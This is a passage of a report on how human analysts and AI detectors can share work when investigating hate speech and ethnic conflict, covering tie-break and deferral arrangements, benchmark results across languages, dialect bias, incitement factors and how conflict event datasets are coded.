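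Book reviews needed a second person in 22% of cases and hotel reviews in 49%, with the other datasets mostly in between. (The rate for expert endoscopists was slightly lower, at 20%, according to the supplementary figures.) At these rates, a team with 1,000 posts would make roughly 1,220 to 1,490 judgements. Berger and colleagues didn't test whether advised analysts would have done as well with the same extra hours.

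The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the researchers sorted these people into thirds by accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the best third, weak first judges scored 17 points higher than they did with advice, and strong ones scored 5.6 points higher. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, all first judges did slightly worse than with advice. A senior analyst's time is probably better spent on disputed posts than on a first reading of every post.

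### What happens when person and machine disagree

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the two arrangements settled those cases very differently.

| Who decided | When the machine was right | When the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person who received advice | Adopted it 34% of the time | Rejected it 80% of the time |
| A tie-breaker | Sided with the machine 71% of the time | Rejected its answer 47% of the time |

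People who received the machine's advice mostly kept their first answer. This protected them from bad advice, but they also missed most of the benefit of good advice. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, but she also works unaided. Cases that mislead the machine tend to mislead people too, so she rejected the machine's mistakes slightly less than half the time.

The tie-break made fewer errors overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It beat advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right and trailed it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong, which is exactly when a team hopes that human review will help. The rates for advised people also rest partly on inference. In four datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how many changed their minds by comparing the groups.

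### The two formulas, and an example

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the machine. If all errors are independent, then:

tie-break accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases that the first person and the machine both get right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with her. The third covers cases where only the machine is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it.

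For advice, let *a* be the share of correct advice that people adopt when they disagree with the machine, and *f* the share of wrong advice they adopt:

advice accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − h)ma

In a simple example, an analyst is right on 70% of cases, a machine is right on 80%, and both are right on 56%. Only the analyst is right on 14%, and only the machine on 24%. A tie-breaker as accurate as the analyst gets 70% of these disputed cases right, which adds 26.6 points and brings the total to 82.6%. If the analyst instead sees the machine's advice and responds at the average rates above, they keep their answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right and switch in 34% of the cases where only the machine was right, for a total of 75.4%.

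The 82.6% is optimistic because it assumes that the tie-breaker does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong. With the observed rates of 71% when the machine is right and 47% when it is wrong, the total falls to about 79.6%, no better than the machine alone. The table repeats the calculation for other machines, always with analysts who are right 70% of the time. All of these totals are illustrative calculations.

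| Machine accuracy | Advice | Tie-break, independent errors | Tie-break, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.1% | 70.0% | 62.1% |
| 70% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 85.5% |

The last column is rough because it uses tie-breakers whose errors overlap with the machine's but a first analyst whose errors don't. The published averages still support the same conclusion. Under the same calculation, the reported shares of agreement and disagreement imply that the tie-break is right about 77% of the time and advice about 73.5%, while the AI alone was right 77% of the time. At that level, using the tie-break means that a person has approved each result, with little or no loss of accuracy.

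If the machine is right only half the time, the observed rates imply that the tie-break makes more errors than advice does, and that both make more errors than the analyst working alone. This could easily happen on unfamiliar material. The deepfake detectors that Postiglione and colleagues pooled were right on only 61% of home videos. At that accuracy, the tie-break in this example would be right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than one analyst alone, and the team would be paying for a second analyst. The team should test the machine on the new material before counting its output as a vote.

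With a tie-break, a team can detect a drop in the machine's accuracy by tracking how often the machine and the analyst disagree, without knowing any of the correct answers. In the example, they disagree on 38% of cases when the machine is right 80% of the time, and on 50% when it is right half the time. The rate won't rise, however, if a new kind of fake deceives the analyst as well.

### Would better advice close the gap?

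Advice can disappoint because people can't tell good advice from bad, or because they accept too little or too much of it whatever its quality. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory:

d′ = z(a) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(a) + z(f)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that a person is as likely to adopt wrong advice as right advice, and a positive *c* means that the person leans towards rejecting advice. On average, people adopted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. They had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but were reluctant to change their minds. To match the 82.6% in the example, an analyst who rejected 80% of wrong advice would have to adopt about 64% of correct advice, nearly twice the observed share.

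The remedy depends on the task. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%, so people would have made fewer errors by accepting more of its advice. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the machine 84%, so accepting more advice wouldn't have helped. People could have matched the tie-break only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

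Explanations are supposed to provide that improvement. Four of the datasets included conditions in which people saw an explanation of the AI's answer, such as highlighting on the words that had influenced it. These 16 conditions covered another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The tie-break was more accurate than people who saw explanations in 11 conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Among dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice, while the tie-break improved it by about 3 points.

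The 11 wins make the tie-break look somewhat better than it is. In the three largest, participants judging hotel reviews saw highlighted words, a heatmap or similar examples but not the machine's answer, so they weren't receiving advice in the ordinary sense. All three losses came from the same hotel reviews, when participants did see the answer. A tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time does little better than chance, so no arrangement that depends on her can do well.

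Advice can also work very well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions together with AI systems were right 81.7% of the time, compared with slightly more than a third of the time alone. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI responses. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have been right about three-quarters of the time, so the people improved even on that. This improvement is unusual, because in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. One plausible reason is that people can often recognise a correct answer that they couldn't have produced. For example, an analyst who has no idea where a video was filmed can compare its ridge line and minaret with satellite images once a tool suggests a village, but she has no such check for a program's output that a face is 87%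 fake.

### Shared errors and unequal costs

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tie-break with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the tie-break was up to 10 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. They calculated that it is most likely to beat both the machine and the human majority when people and machine are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. If people and machine give nearly identical answers, the tie-break can't beat both, because the second person is seldom called and usually repeats what the others have said.

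Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, which investigators rarely do. Suppose an analyst and a program each catch 80% of inciting posts and wrongly flag 10% of the others, with independent errors. A team could treat a post as inciting only if both flag it, treat it as inciting if either does, or have a second analyst of the same ability settle disagreements.

| Rule | Inciting posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged |
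|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 64% | 1% |
| Either may flag | 96% | 19% |
| Tie-break | 90% | 3% |
| Tie-break with a more sensitive program | 94% | 6% |

The last row assumes that the team has lowered the program's threshold until it catches 95% of inciting posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others. The two analysts filter out most of the extra false alarms. A team that fears false accusations more than missed posts would raise the threshold instead. Adjusting a threshold is much easier than training analysts to make a particular kind of mistake, which is one of the tie-break's practical advantages.

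### Letting the machine decide some cases

Deferral developed from *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. The two measures of its performance, the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on those cases, don't depend on what happens to the remaining cases.

Passing a program's uncertain cases to an analyst reduces errors only if the analyst is more accurate on those cases than the program. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 posts. It is right on 95% of the 700 it classifies with high confidence but on only 55% of the other 300, so alone it makes 170 mistakes. If an analyst is right on 75% of the difficult posts, giving her those 300 cuts the total to 110. If the posts are in a dialect she reads badly and she is right on only half, the total rises to 185, even though the program's low confidence was justified.

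*Learning to defer* takes the person's ability into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that labels the post together with a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the person decides. The ideal rejector sends a post to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A classifier with 85% confidence in its label should therefore defer to a specialist who is right 95% of the time on such posts, but one with 60% confidence should keep the post if the person would only be guessing.

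Training the two components together also lets the model concentrate on the kinds of post that the analyst doesn't already handle well. This helps because a small model that has to learn every kind may do badly on all of them. The analyst may also have information that the model lacks, such as who runs a channel. But the method needs examples that record both the analyst's answer and the correct one. A human rights group with two Amharic speakers probably can't collect these, though a platform with thousands of moderators can.

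*Conformal risk control* deals with a simpler question, how high the confidence threshold has to be. The team chooses an error rate it can tolerate, labels a random sample of posts, and counts the confident mistakes, meaning posts that the program would have decided alone and got wrong. In the standard version, it picks the lowest threshold at which:

(confident mistakes + 1) ÷ (labelled posts + 1) ≤ tolerated error rate

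With 199 labelled posts and a tolerance of 5%, the team can accept nine confident mistakes, because adding one to both numbers gives 10 ÷ 200, which is 5%. The guarantee holds whatever program the team uses, but only on average and only for new posts that resemble the sample.

The 5% is also a share of all posts, including those that people decide. If the program decides only half the posts, as many as 10% of its own decisions could be wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes rules that limit the error rate among the answers a system releases without review, and works out how many expert evaluations this requires. That error rate is more useful to a team that intends to publish the machine's labels.

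### The CARE system

A fixed threshold doesn't improve the program, so a weak program may keep sending most of its cases to people. *CAREFUL JUDGE* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) presents CARE, a system that learns from each case it passes to a person. For each post, CARE uses past human decisions on similar posts to adjust the detector's answer and confidence. If the adjusted confidence is below a threshold calibrated on those decisions, a person decides, and CARE can use that decision to correct later answers.

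The researchers tested CARE on HateBench, a set of text responses that people had labelled as hateful or not, using eight existing detectors with error rates from 14.5% to 44.7%. With a target error rate of 5%, CARE sent 15.6% to 30.2% of the responses to people, depending on the detector. Its final error rate averaged between 3.71% and 5.31%, so it didn't always meet the target. Calibrated escalation without learning sent 36% to 71% of the responses to people.

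With Google's Perspective as the detector, CARE sent 41.4% of the first 500 posts to humans and 16.8% of the last 500. Over the whole run, it sent 21.5% to humans and made errors on 3.71% of all posts, or about 4.7% of those it decided itself. A stricter target of 1% raised the share sent to humans from 21.5% to 42.2%.

These error rates assume that the person is always right. In the experiment, the benchmark's own labels stood in for human judgements, so every post that CARE passed to a reviewer counted as correct. If real reviewers got 10% of those posts wrong, the overall error rate with Perspective would rise from 3.7% to about 5.9%, and a reviewer error rate above 6% would break the 5% target. Reviewers could easily do worse, since they receive the difficult posts. Their mistakes would also feed back into the corrections and the threshold. The method controls disagreement with the reviewer,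 which is the same as error only when the reviewer is reliable. If reviewers and the detector both missed a coded insult, for example, CARE would count the detector's answer as correct.

The other main assumption is that each post is a random draw from the same population. HateBench comes close to this because it used randomised streams from a single collection. But posts about a conflict arrive in bursts, and the vocabulary can change overnight after a massacre or an election. Suppose CARE's error rate on the posts it decides alone jumped from 4.7% to 20% while its confidence stayed the same. The overall error rate would be nearly 16%, and only the posts on which CARE had low confidence would provide evidence of the change.

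Even in a stable stream, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all posts. That average could be 5% with an error rate of 3% on nine-tenths of posts and 23% on a minority language that makes up the rest. Zhang and colleagues found fairly even results across traffic situations in a driving dataset, but the guarantee doesn't ensure even results across languages. They also acknowledge that their experiments used computational shortcuts that depart from the theory.

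CARE's savings on hate speech are a good reason for investigators to try this kind of system for sorting posts, but they don't justify publishing its labels without checking a random sample of the posts that no person reviewed.

### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's reliability also varies during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy cases. In an existing set of image labels, Mou and colleagues also found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

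Ordinary learning to defer ignores such changes in the reviewer's performance. Mou and colleagues built a version that takes into account when in a session a case arrives and how well the reviewer has done on recent cases. It passes her more cases when she is doing well. On 24,783 English tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.35 percentage points, for example from 90.7% to 92.05% when the reviewer's performance steadily declined.

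Those reviewers were simulated, and their accuracy rose or fell over just ten tweets. The researchers chose accuracy curves that crossed the machine's, so each reviewer was more accurate than the machine for only part of the run. They also replayed the real answers of three image annotators and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers each, the smallest gain could be due to chance. They haven't tested the system with real moderators.

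The researchers recognise that this design reduces human oversight as the reviewer tires, because the machine takes over more cases. If it stops sending her cases, it also can't detect that she has recovered. A platform that must act within minutes may have to accept these drawbacks. Investigators can usually leave the difficult posts until the next morning, which seems a better response to fatigue than letting the machine decide cases it had classified with low confidence.

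Fatigue affects the other arrangements too. A tired analyst may check the machine's advice less, and two analysts at the end of the same shift may miss the same things. It would make sense to give disputed cases to a rested analyst.

### Choosing an arrangement

The choice of method depends first on how accurate the analyst and the machine are on the team's own material. A tie-break works best when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If the machine is far better, a weak tie-breaker will overrule it too often, and deferral makes more sense for decisions that don't need a person's approval. If the machine is far worse or nobody has tested it, the team should use it only for triage. Analysts then decide what each post means, though a bad ranking can still hide evidence from them.

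Advice is the better choice when the analyst can quickly check the machine's answer against something outside the item, as with a suggested location. It is a poor choice when the machine gives only a score for a category without clear boundaries, because the analyst can only compare the score with her own impression.

Using a tie-break on a million posts would require a million first judgements and perhaps 220,000 to 490,000 second ones, so triage and deferral are the only realistic ways to begin. A team can then use a tie-break on the few thousand posts that will support its findings, with the program set to lean towards whichever error would do less harm.

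Deferral is safest for decisions the team can reverse, such as which posts go to a translator first. The team shouldn't use it to decide what to delete or whom to name. A tie-break isn't enough for naming someone either if both analysts have only looked at the same face, as the wrongful arrests showed.

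## How should the work be divided when analysing hate speech?

Using a tie-break to settle a disagreement between an analyst and a program assumes that one of them is right. With hate speech, it is often unclear whether either is, because careful readers who speak the language can disagree about the same post. Some of what makes posts hard for programs to classify also makes them hard for people.

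### Why the task is hard

Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on people for belonging to a protected group, such as an ethnic or religious group. Offensive language is abusive but doesn't attack people on that basis. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025), a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, gives the example of an Amharic tweet that calls someone a thief and a renegade. The tweet is abusive rather than hateful because it insults one person. The same words about everyone in an ethnic group would be hateful, but a program that has mainly learned to recognise insults may give both posts the same score.

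People also repeat hateful words to object to them. Suppose a woman posts, "The radio host called us cockroaches again. Why is he still on air?" A program that searches for the word "cockroaches" will flag her along with the host, and anyone charting its results would count her complaint as an attack.

Other posts contain no hostile words. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in language technology and moderation. One recalled that people used the Swahili word *madoadoa*, "spots", to spread hatred around the Kenyan election of 2007–08. By the 2022 election, they had switched to phrases from a popular song, so a list of terms from the earlier election would have missed the new phrases.

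Readers may also disagree because they have had different experiences. A researcher who works on Tamil told Shahid and colleagues that paid annotators, who are usually men, would rate the comment "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. Survivors of harassment on her team recognised it as part of the abuse that Indian women receive online.

### One day of tweets in eight languages

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how well programs identify hate speech in ordinary posts. They sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly over 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and included extra English tweets from four countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy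 at the time. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

The annotators agreed only moderately, with a *kappa* of 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one set of 423 tweets finally labelled "hateful", all three annotators had chosen that label for only 103, and only one annotator had chosen it for 169. Tonneau checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful, so the final labels depend a good deal on one person's reading of the policy.

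Tonneau and colleagues then tested Google's Perspective, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and popular open-source detectors on these tweets. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only by wrongly flagging a great many harmless tweets. Of the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful. The programs also misclassified quotations of hate speech as hate speech. GPT-5.1 received only the text of one tweet at a time, so a newer model that was also given the conversation might do better.

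The same programs were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average rate of one hateful tweet in 345, a million tweets would include about 2,900 hateful ones. An analyst who read the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read. The other 1,450 would be scattered among the remaining 968,000.

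The quality of the ranking varied greatly by language. *Average precision* measures this quality by averaging the precision at each point in the list where a hateful tweet appears. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the base rate.

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Annotators' agreement (kappa) | Average precision of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
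| French | 181 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The best detector did worst at ranking Turkish tweets, although Turkish annotators agreed with one another most. Its second-best ranking was for Spanish tweets, where annotators agreed least. So a team can't assume that a program will do well in a language just because the team's analysts find the posts easy to judge. Small differences in the table mean little, since some languages had only a few dozen hateful tweets.

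### What the simulated triage achieved

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a platform whose moderators read the highest-ranked tweets first. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet, so the platform could review about 267 different tweets a day per moderator. They took staff numbers from a report that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023, and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. They also assumed that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and that the platform removes each one shortly after it is posted.

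The aim was to reduce exposure, which the researchers estimated from likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. They ranked tweets by:

score = predicted hatefulness × log(1 + early engagement)

With the reported number of moderators, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages with staffing figures. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators could have achieved a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The differences came from both the number of tweets and the quality of the ranking.

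Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reader per tweet instead of three, it would require about 7,200 positions and cost 2.6%. The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, and that current technology would allow much more moderation. The cost estimate for English supports this, since an 80% reduction would cost 1.3% of revenue. But the estimates include only wages, and the simulated moderators never make mistakes, although the real annotators often disagreed. The data also come from a single day in 2022, in languages chosen partly because researchers had already built hate speech datasets for them.

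### Languages of ethnic conflict

Investigators of ethnic violence often work in languages that this test didn't cover. For AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues trained native speakers to label tweets from 2012 to 2023 as hateful, abusive or neutral, and another native speaker checked quality in each language. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class in nine of the 15 languages. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The columns show scores for AfroXLMR-76L, a small model that the researchers trained on all the AfriHate languages, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 20 examples in its instructions.

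| Language | Annotators | Agreement (kappa) | Small trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 5 | 0.55 | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 0.46 | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 9 | 0.63 | 80 | 73 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 0.81 | 79 | 82 |
| Amharic | 11 | 0.63 | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.75 | 73 | 41 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 0.65 | 49 | 57 |
| Somali | 7 | 0.46 | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 4 | 0.68 | 12 | 53 |

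These scores are far higher than the results on ordinary tweets, mainly because hate was much more common in the test. The researchers had searched for hostile keywords and for accounts known for abuse, and 58% of the Tigrinya tweets they kept were hateful. Precision would fall sharply in a general feed. The Yoruba scores are also unreliable, since the whole Yoruba collection contained only 150 hateful tweets. The kappa values come from a different formula, so they aren't comparable with those for Twitter's eight languages.

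The label "hate" also covers different things in the two studies. AfriHate includes attacks on people for their politics, whereas Twitter's policy didn't protect political groups. AfriHate's annotators marked politics as a target in 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful Tigrinya tweets, and ethnicity in 573. A model trained on these tweets may therefore mostly detect hostility towards parties and politicians. In Ethiopia, where many parties have an ethnic base, an analyst has to work out whether an insult to a party is also an attack on an ethnic group.

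*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Tigrinya collection, in which nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments for abuse rather than hate. A small model trained only on Tigrinya text, then fine-tuned on these comments, reached an F1 of 86.7. GPT-4o scored 71.1 without examples, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 79.3 with a few. When the researchers added the video's title and description, GPT-4o's score without examples rose to 74.7. Half of the test comments were abusive, compared with about 14% of comments drawn at random, so this test, too, overstates how well the models would do on ordinary comments. Newer general models may have closed the gap, but a team can test a small specialised model alongside them at little cost.

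About 64% of the Tigrinya comments that Gaim and colleagues collected contained words in Latin letters, with improvised spellings. Specialists told Shahid and colleagues that common collection tools often mistake such text for English. A team that filters posts by language before running a detector may therefore lose much of its material without knowing it.

Moderators can also lack the language knowledge they need. One industry practitioner in the interviews said a company had assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Native speakers may also need to come from the right region. Muhammad and colleagues found that the Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. They say that models built on their data shouldn't remove posts automatically and should always be used alongside native or near-native speakers.

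A team covering several regions should therefore recruit readers from each of them and keep every reader's judgement. If a northern reader finds a post friendly and a southern reader finds it insulting, a majority vote hides the reason for the disagreement. The team needs to find out where the author and the audience come from, and if it can't, it should report the meaning as disputed.

### Dialect bias

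A tool can also treat dialects of one language differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators of widely used training data had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Models trained on this data learned the bias and were up to twice as likely to call these tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call them offensive when told the author's likely dialect or race, so some of the bias came from annotators misjudging how the words were being used.

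Large language models are still sensitive to dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested how three of them rated toxicity in 60 varieties from ten language groups. The models' ratings varied with dialect, but differed even more from human ratings. Many of the test sentences were artificially converted from a standard language, so the effects could be larger or smaller with real dialect. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The study didn't test hate speech detection, but it suggests that a model can be biased against a writer because of their dialect.

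Tools can also underestimate toxicity, as Perspective did for Swahili and Hindi in research cited by Shahid and colleagues. In an ethnic conflict, where dialect can indicate which community a person belongs to, a biased tool could make one side look more hateful than the other. A team can check for this by asking speakers of each dialect to pick out a few hundred harmless posts, then comparing how many the tool flags in each dialect. The team should do the same with hateful posts to compare recall.

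### Moderation and investigation

A platform has to decide quickly whether each post breaks its rules, and it mostly wants to limit how many people see the ones that do. An investigator has time to study a small number of posts, but must establish who said what, to whom and with what likely effect. A ranking of posts that suits a platform may therefore be wrong for an investigator.

In the triage simulation, for example, any tweet without engagement in its first ten minutes scores zero, however hateful it is, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets scored zero for this reason. Weighting by engagement makes sense for a platform, because the top 11% of hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement. But an investigator would miss a threat posted to a small local audience, or an early post from an account that later became influential. Investigators should rank by hatefulness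 and use engagement separately, to study how far a post spread.

Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months because the tweet was deleted or the account was suspended. The rate was only slightly higher than for other tweets, which they treat as evidence of weak moderation. For investigators, it means that about one in five relevant posts may be gone within half a year unless the team has already saved them.

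The difference is greatest when an investigator asks whether someone incited violence. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which grew out of expert workshops organised by the UN human rights office, sets a high threshold for treating speech as criminal incitement and lists six factors to consider.

| Factor | Question for the analyst | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Was there tension or recent violence between the groups? | A timeline of posts and reported events |
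| Speaker | What authority did the speaker have with this audience? | Follower numbers and links between accounts |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to stir the audience against the group? | Other posts by the same person |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative were the words? | A ranking by hateful or violent wording |
| Extent | How public and frequent was the speech, and how many people did it reach? | Counts of views, shares and copies |
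| Likelihood, including imminence | Was there a reasonable probability that people would act on it? | The timing of posts and later attacks |

A text classifier directly helps assess only content and form, and even there it may miss a coded threat. Other software can count copies of a post or map an account's followers, which helps with the speaker and the extent. An analyst with local knowledge has to judge context, intent and likelihood. Suppose a farmer with 40 followers and a militia commander both post, "Time to clear the weeds before the rains." A classifier that uses only the text gives both posts the same score. An analyst may know that the commander's fighters call a neighbouring people "weeds" and attacked one of its villages the day before.

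Intent is especially hard to infer from a score. Under the plan, negligence and recklessness aren't enough, so the analyst needs evidence of what the speaker was trying to do. To establish likelihood, the analyst has to show a real risk of violence, but doesn't have to prove that violence followed. If an attack followed the commander's post, its timing would be useful evidence, though the attackers might never have seen the post.

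This suggests that a program should rank the saved posts, and two readers who know the language and region should separately judge the highest-ranked ones. An analyst would then apply the six factors to the few posts that may amount to incitement. CARE, the system that passes uncertain cases to people and learns from their answers, could reduce the reading needed for a broad chart of hostile posts. It would not help with the six factors, because the benchmark used to test it covers only whether a text is hateful.

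### Checking what the ranking missed

The readers in this arrangement never see most of the low-scored posts, so the team needs to sample them. Suppose it draws 1,000 at random and finds no hate. If 0.3% of low-scored posts were hateful, a sample of this size would contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 hateful posts in a million low-scored ones.

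Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit is about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* items contains no cases. The rule is one-sided, so its limit is slightly lower than the top of the two-sided Wilson interval, which is just under 0.4% here.

The empty sample's upper limit of 0.3% is above the 0.29% rate of hateful tweets in the whole feed, so the sample can't rule out a ranking that did no better than chance. If half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, as Tonneau and colleagues found, the rate among the rest would be about 0.15%. A sample of 1,000 from the rest would then contain no hateful tweets about 22% of the time, even though the ranking had missed half the hateful tweets.

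Lowering the limit to 0.03%, or 300 posts in a million, requires a sample of 10,000 posts with no hate speech among them. At 100 posts an hour, reading them would take one person 100 hours. Few teams have that much time for every language. A quicker way to check for particular blind spots is to search for posts with local code words, or for replies to known inciters, and see where the program ranked them. If most posts that use *madoadoa* as a threat are near the bottom, the team has found a gap that a random sample would probably miss. The team can't use this kind of search to estimate how much hate the ranking missed overall. It also needs a separate sample of any posts that the language filter excluded.

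### Helping reviewers with context

Teams can't always find enough readers who know the place and the language. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested whether software could give outsiders the context they lack. In a preliminary test, two graduate students from Indonesia and Germany read Korean comments in English translation. Both marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Korean annotators had judged it inoffensive, because Koreans widely condemn the people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule.

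The system works in three steps. GPT-4o picks out references that an outsider might not understand, searches the web and writes a short note about them without judging the comment. Three copies of GPT-4o then use the note to decide whether the comment is offensive. If all three copies agree, their decision is final. Otherwise, three non-native reviewers vote.

On 12 comments, the accuracy of three non-native reviewers rose from 22% to 61% with the notes. Seeing the same comments a second time may have helped them, and 12 hand-picked comments can't establish the size of the effect. On 171 comments, the full system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without the notes. The 95% interval for the full system runs from about 71% to 83%, so the true gain could be small. People had to review only 28 of the 171 comments, a reduction of 83.6%.

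Most of the gain seems to have come before any person was involved. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on the 143 comments where the three copies agreed (about nine more correct), and from 67% to 75% on the 28 that went to people (about two more). No reviewer saw 31 of the system's 38 errors, because the copies had agreed on the wrong answer. Three copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, so an investigator could keep the notes and drop the automatic decisions. The notes would help a reader choose which posts to send to a local analyst, who can also check whether the notes are accurate.

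Reading hateful posts all day can distress even experienced reviewers. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that hides which group a comment attacks and rewrites the abuse in milder words, while letting the reviewer open the original. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, those who used it rated comments as less severe, but their mood and fatigue were no better than those of a control group. They were no less accurate, and they found slightly more of the hateful comments. In interviews, participants still said the tool had protected them, so teams may want to offer it as an option. They should use it only for the first pass, and an analyst has to read the original before making a finding, because the target and the exact words are essential to judging incitement.

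## How should the work be divided when analysing ethnic conflict?

Investigators can read a hateful post themselves, but they mostly learn about attacks in an ethnic conflict from other people's accounts. Someone has to turn those accounts into rows of data before anyone can count or map the attacks. Software can speed up much of this work, but it is least reliable at identifying who attacked whom and why, which investigators need to know to tell whether a conflict is ethnic.

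### How a report becomes a row

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), an open record of attacks by non-state groups, is compiled in the usual way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, describe how a program collects news articles, keeps those with words such as "hostage" or "rebel", and removes obvious duplicates. Researchers then sort the remaining articles into sets, each covering one event. Coders read each set and record the location, target, perpetrator, type of attack, weapons, and number of people killed and wounded.

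Sorting articles into events takes judgement. One article described an attack in Houston, British Columbia, by about 20 people, some with axes, who caused injuries. Another said that "far-left anti-pipeline extremists" had attacked a drilling site beside a forest road. A researcher has to recognise that both articles describe the same event, and a coder then has to decide whether to accept the second article's description of the attackers.

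The type of an event depends on a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a codebook called PLOVER. An activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who stages it is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. A coder who just looks for the words "hunger strike" will label all three events the same way and get two of them wrong.

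### Researchers and programs as coders

Researchers code the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which concentrates on deadly organised violence. Programs code GDELT, a vast database of events in the news, and ICEWS, which began as part of a project to forecast political violence. POLECAT has since replaced ICEWS. *CEHA* (2024), which introduces a small dataset on the Horn of Africa, compares their sizes:

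| Dataset | Coder | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Machine | 1979–2024 | 563 million |
| POLECAT | Machine | 2010–2024 | 6.2 million |
| ACLED | Researchers | 1997–2024 | 1.3 million |
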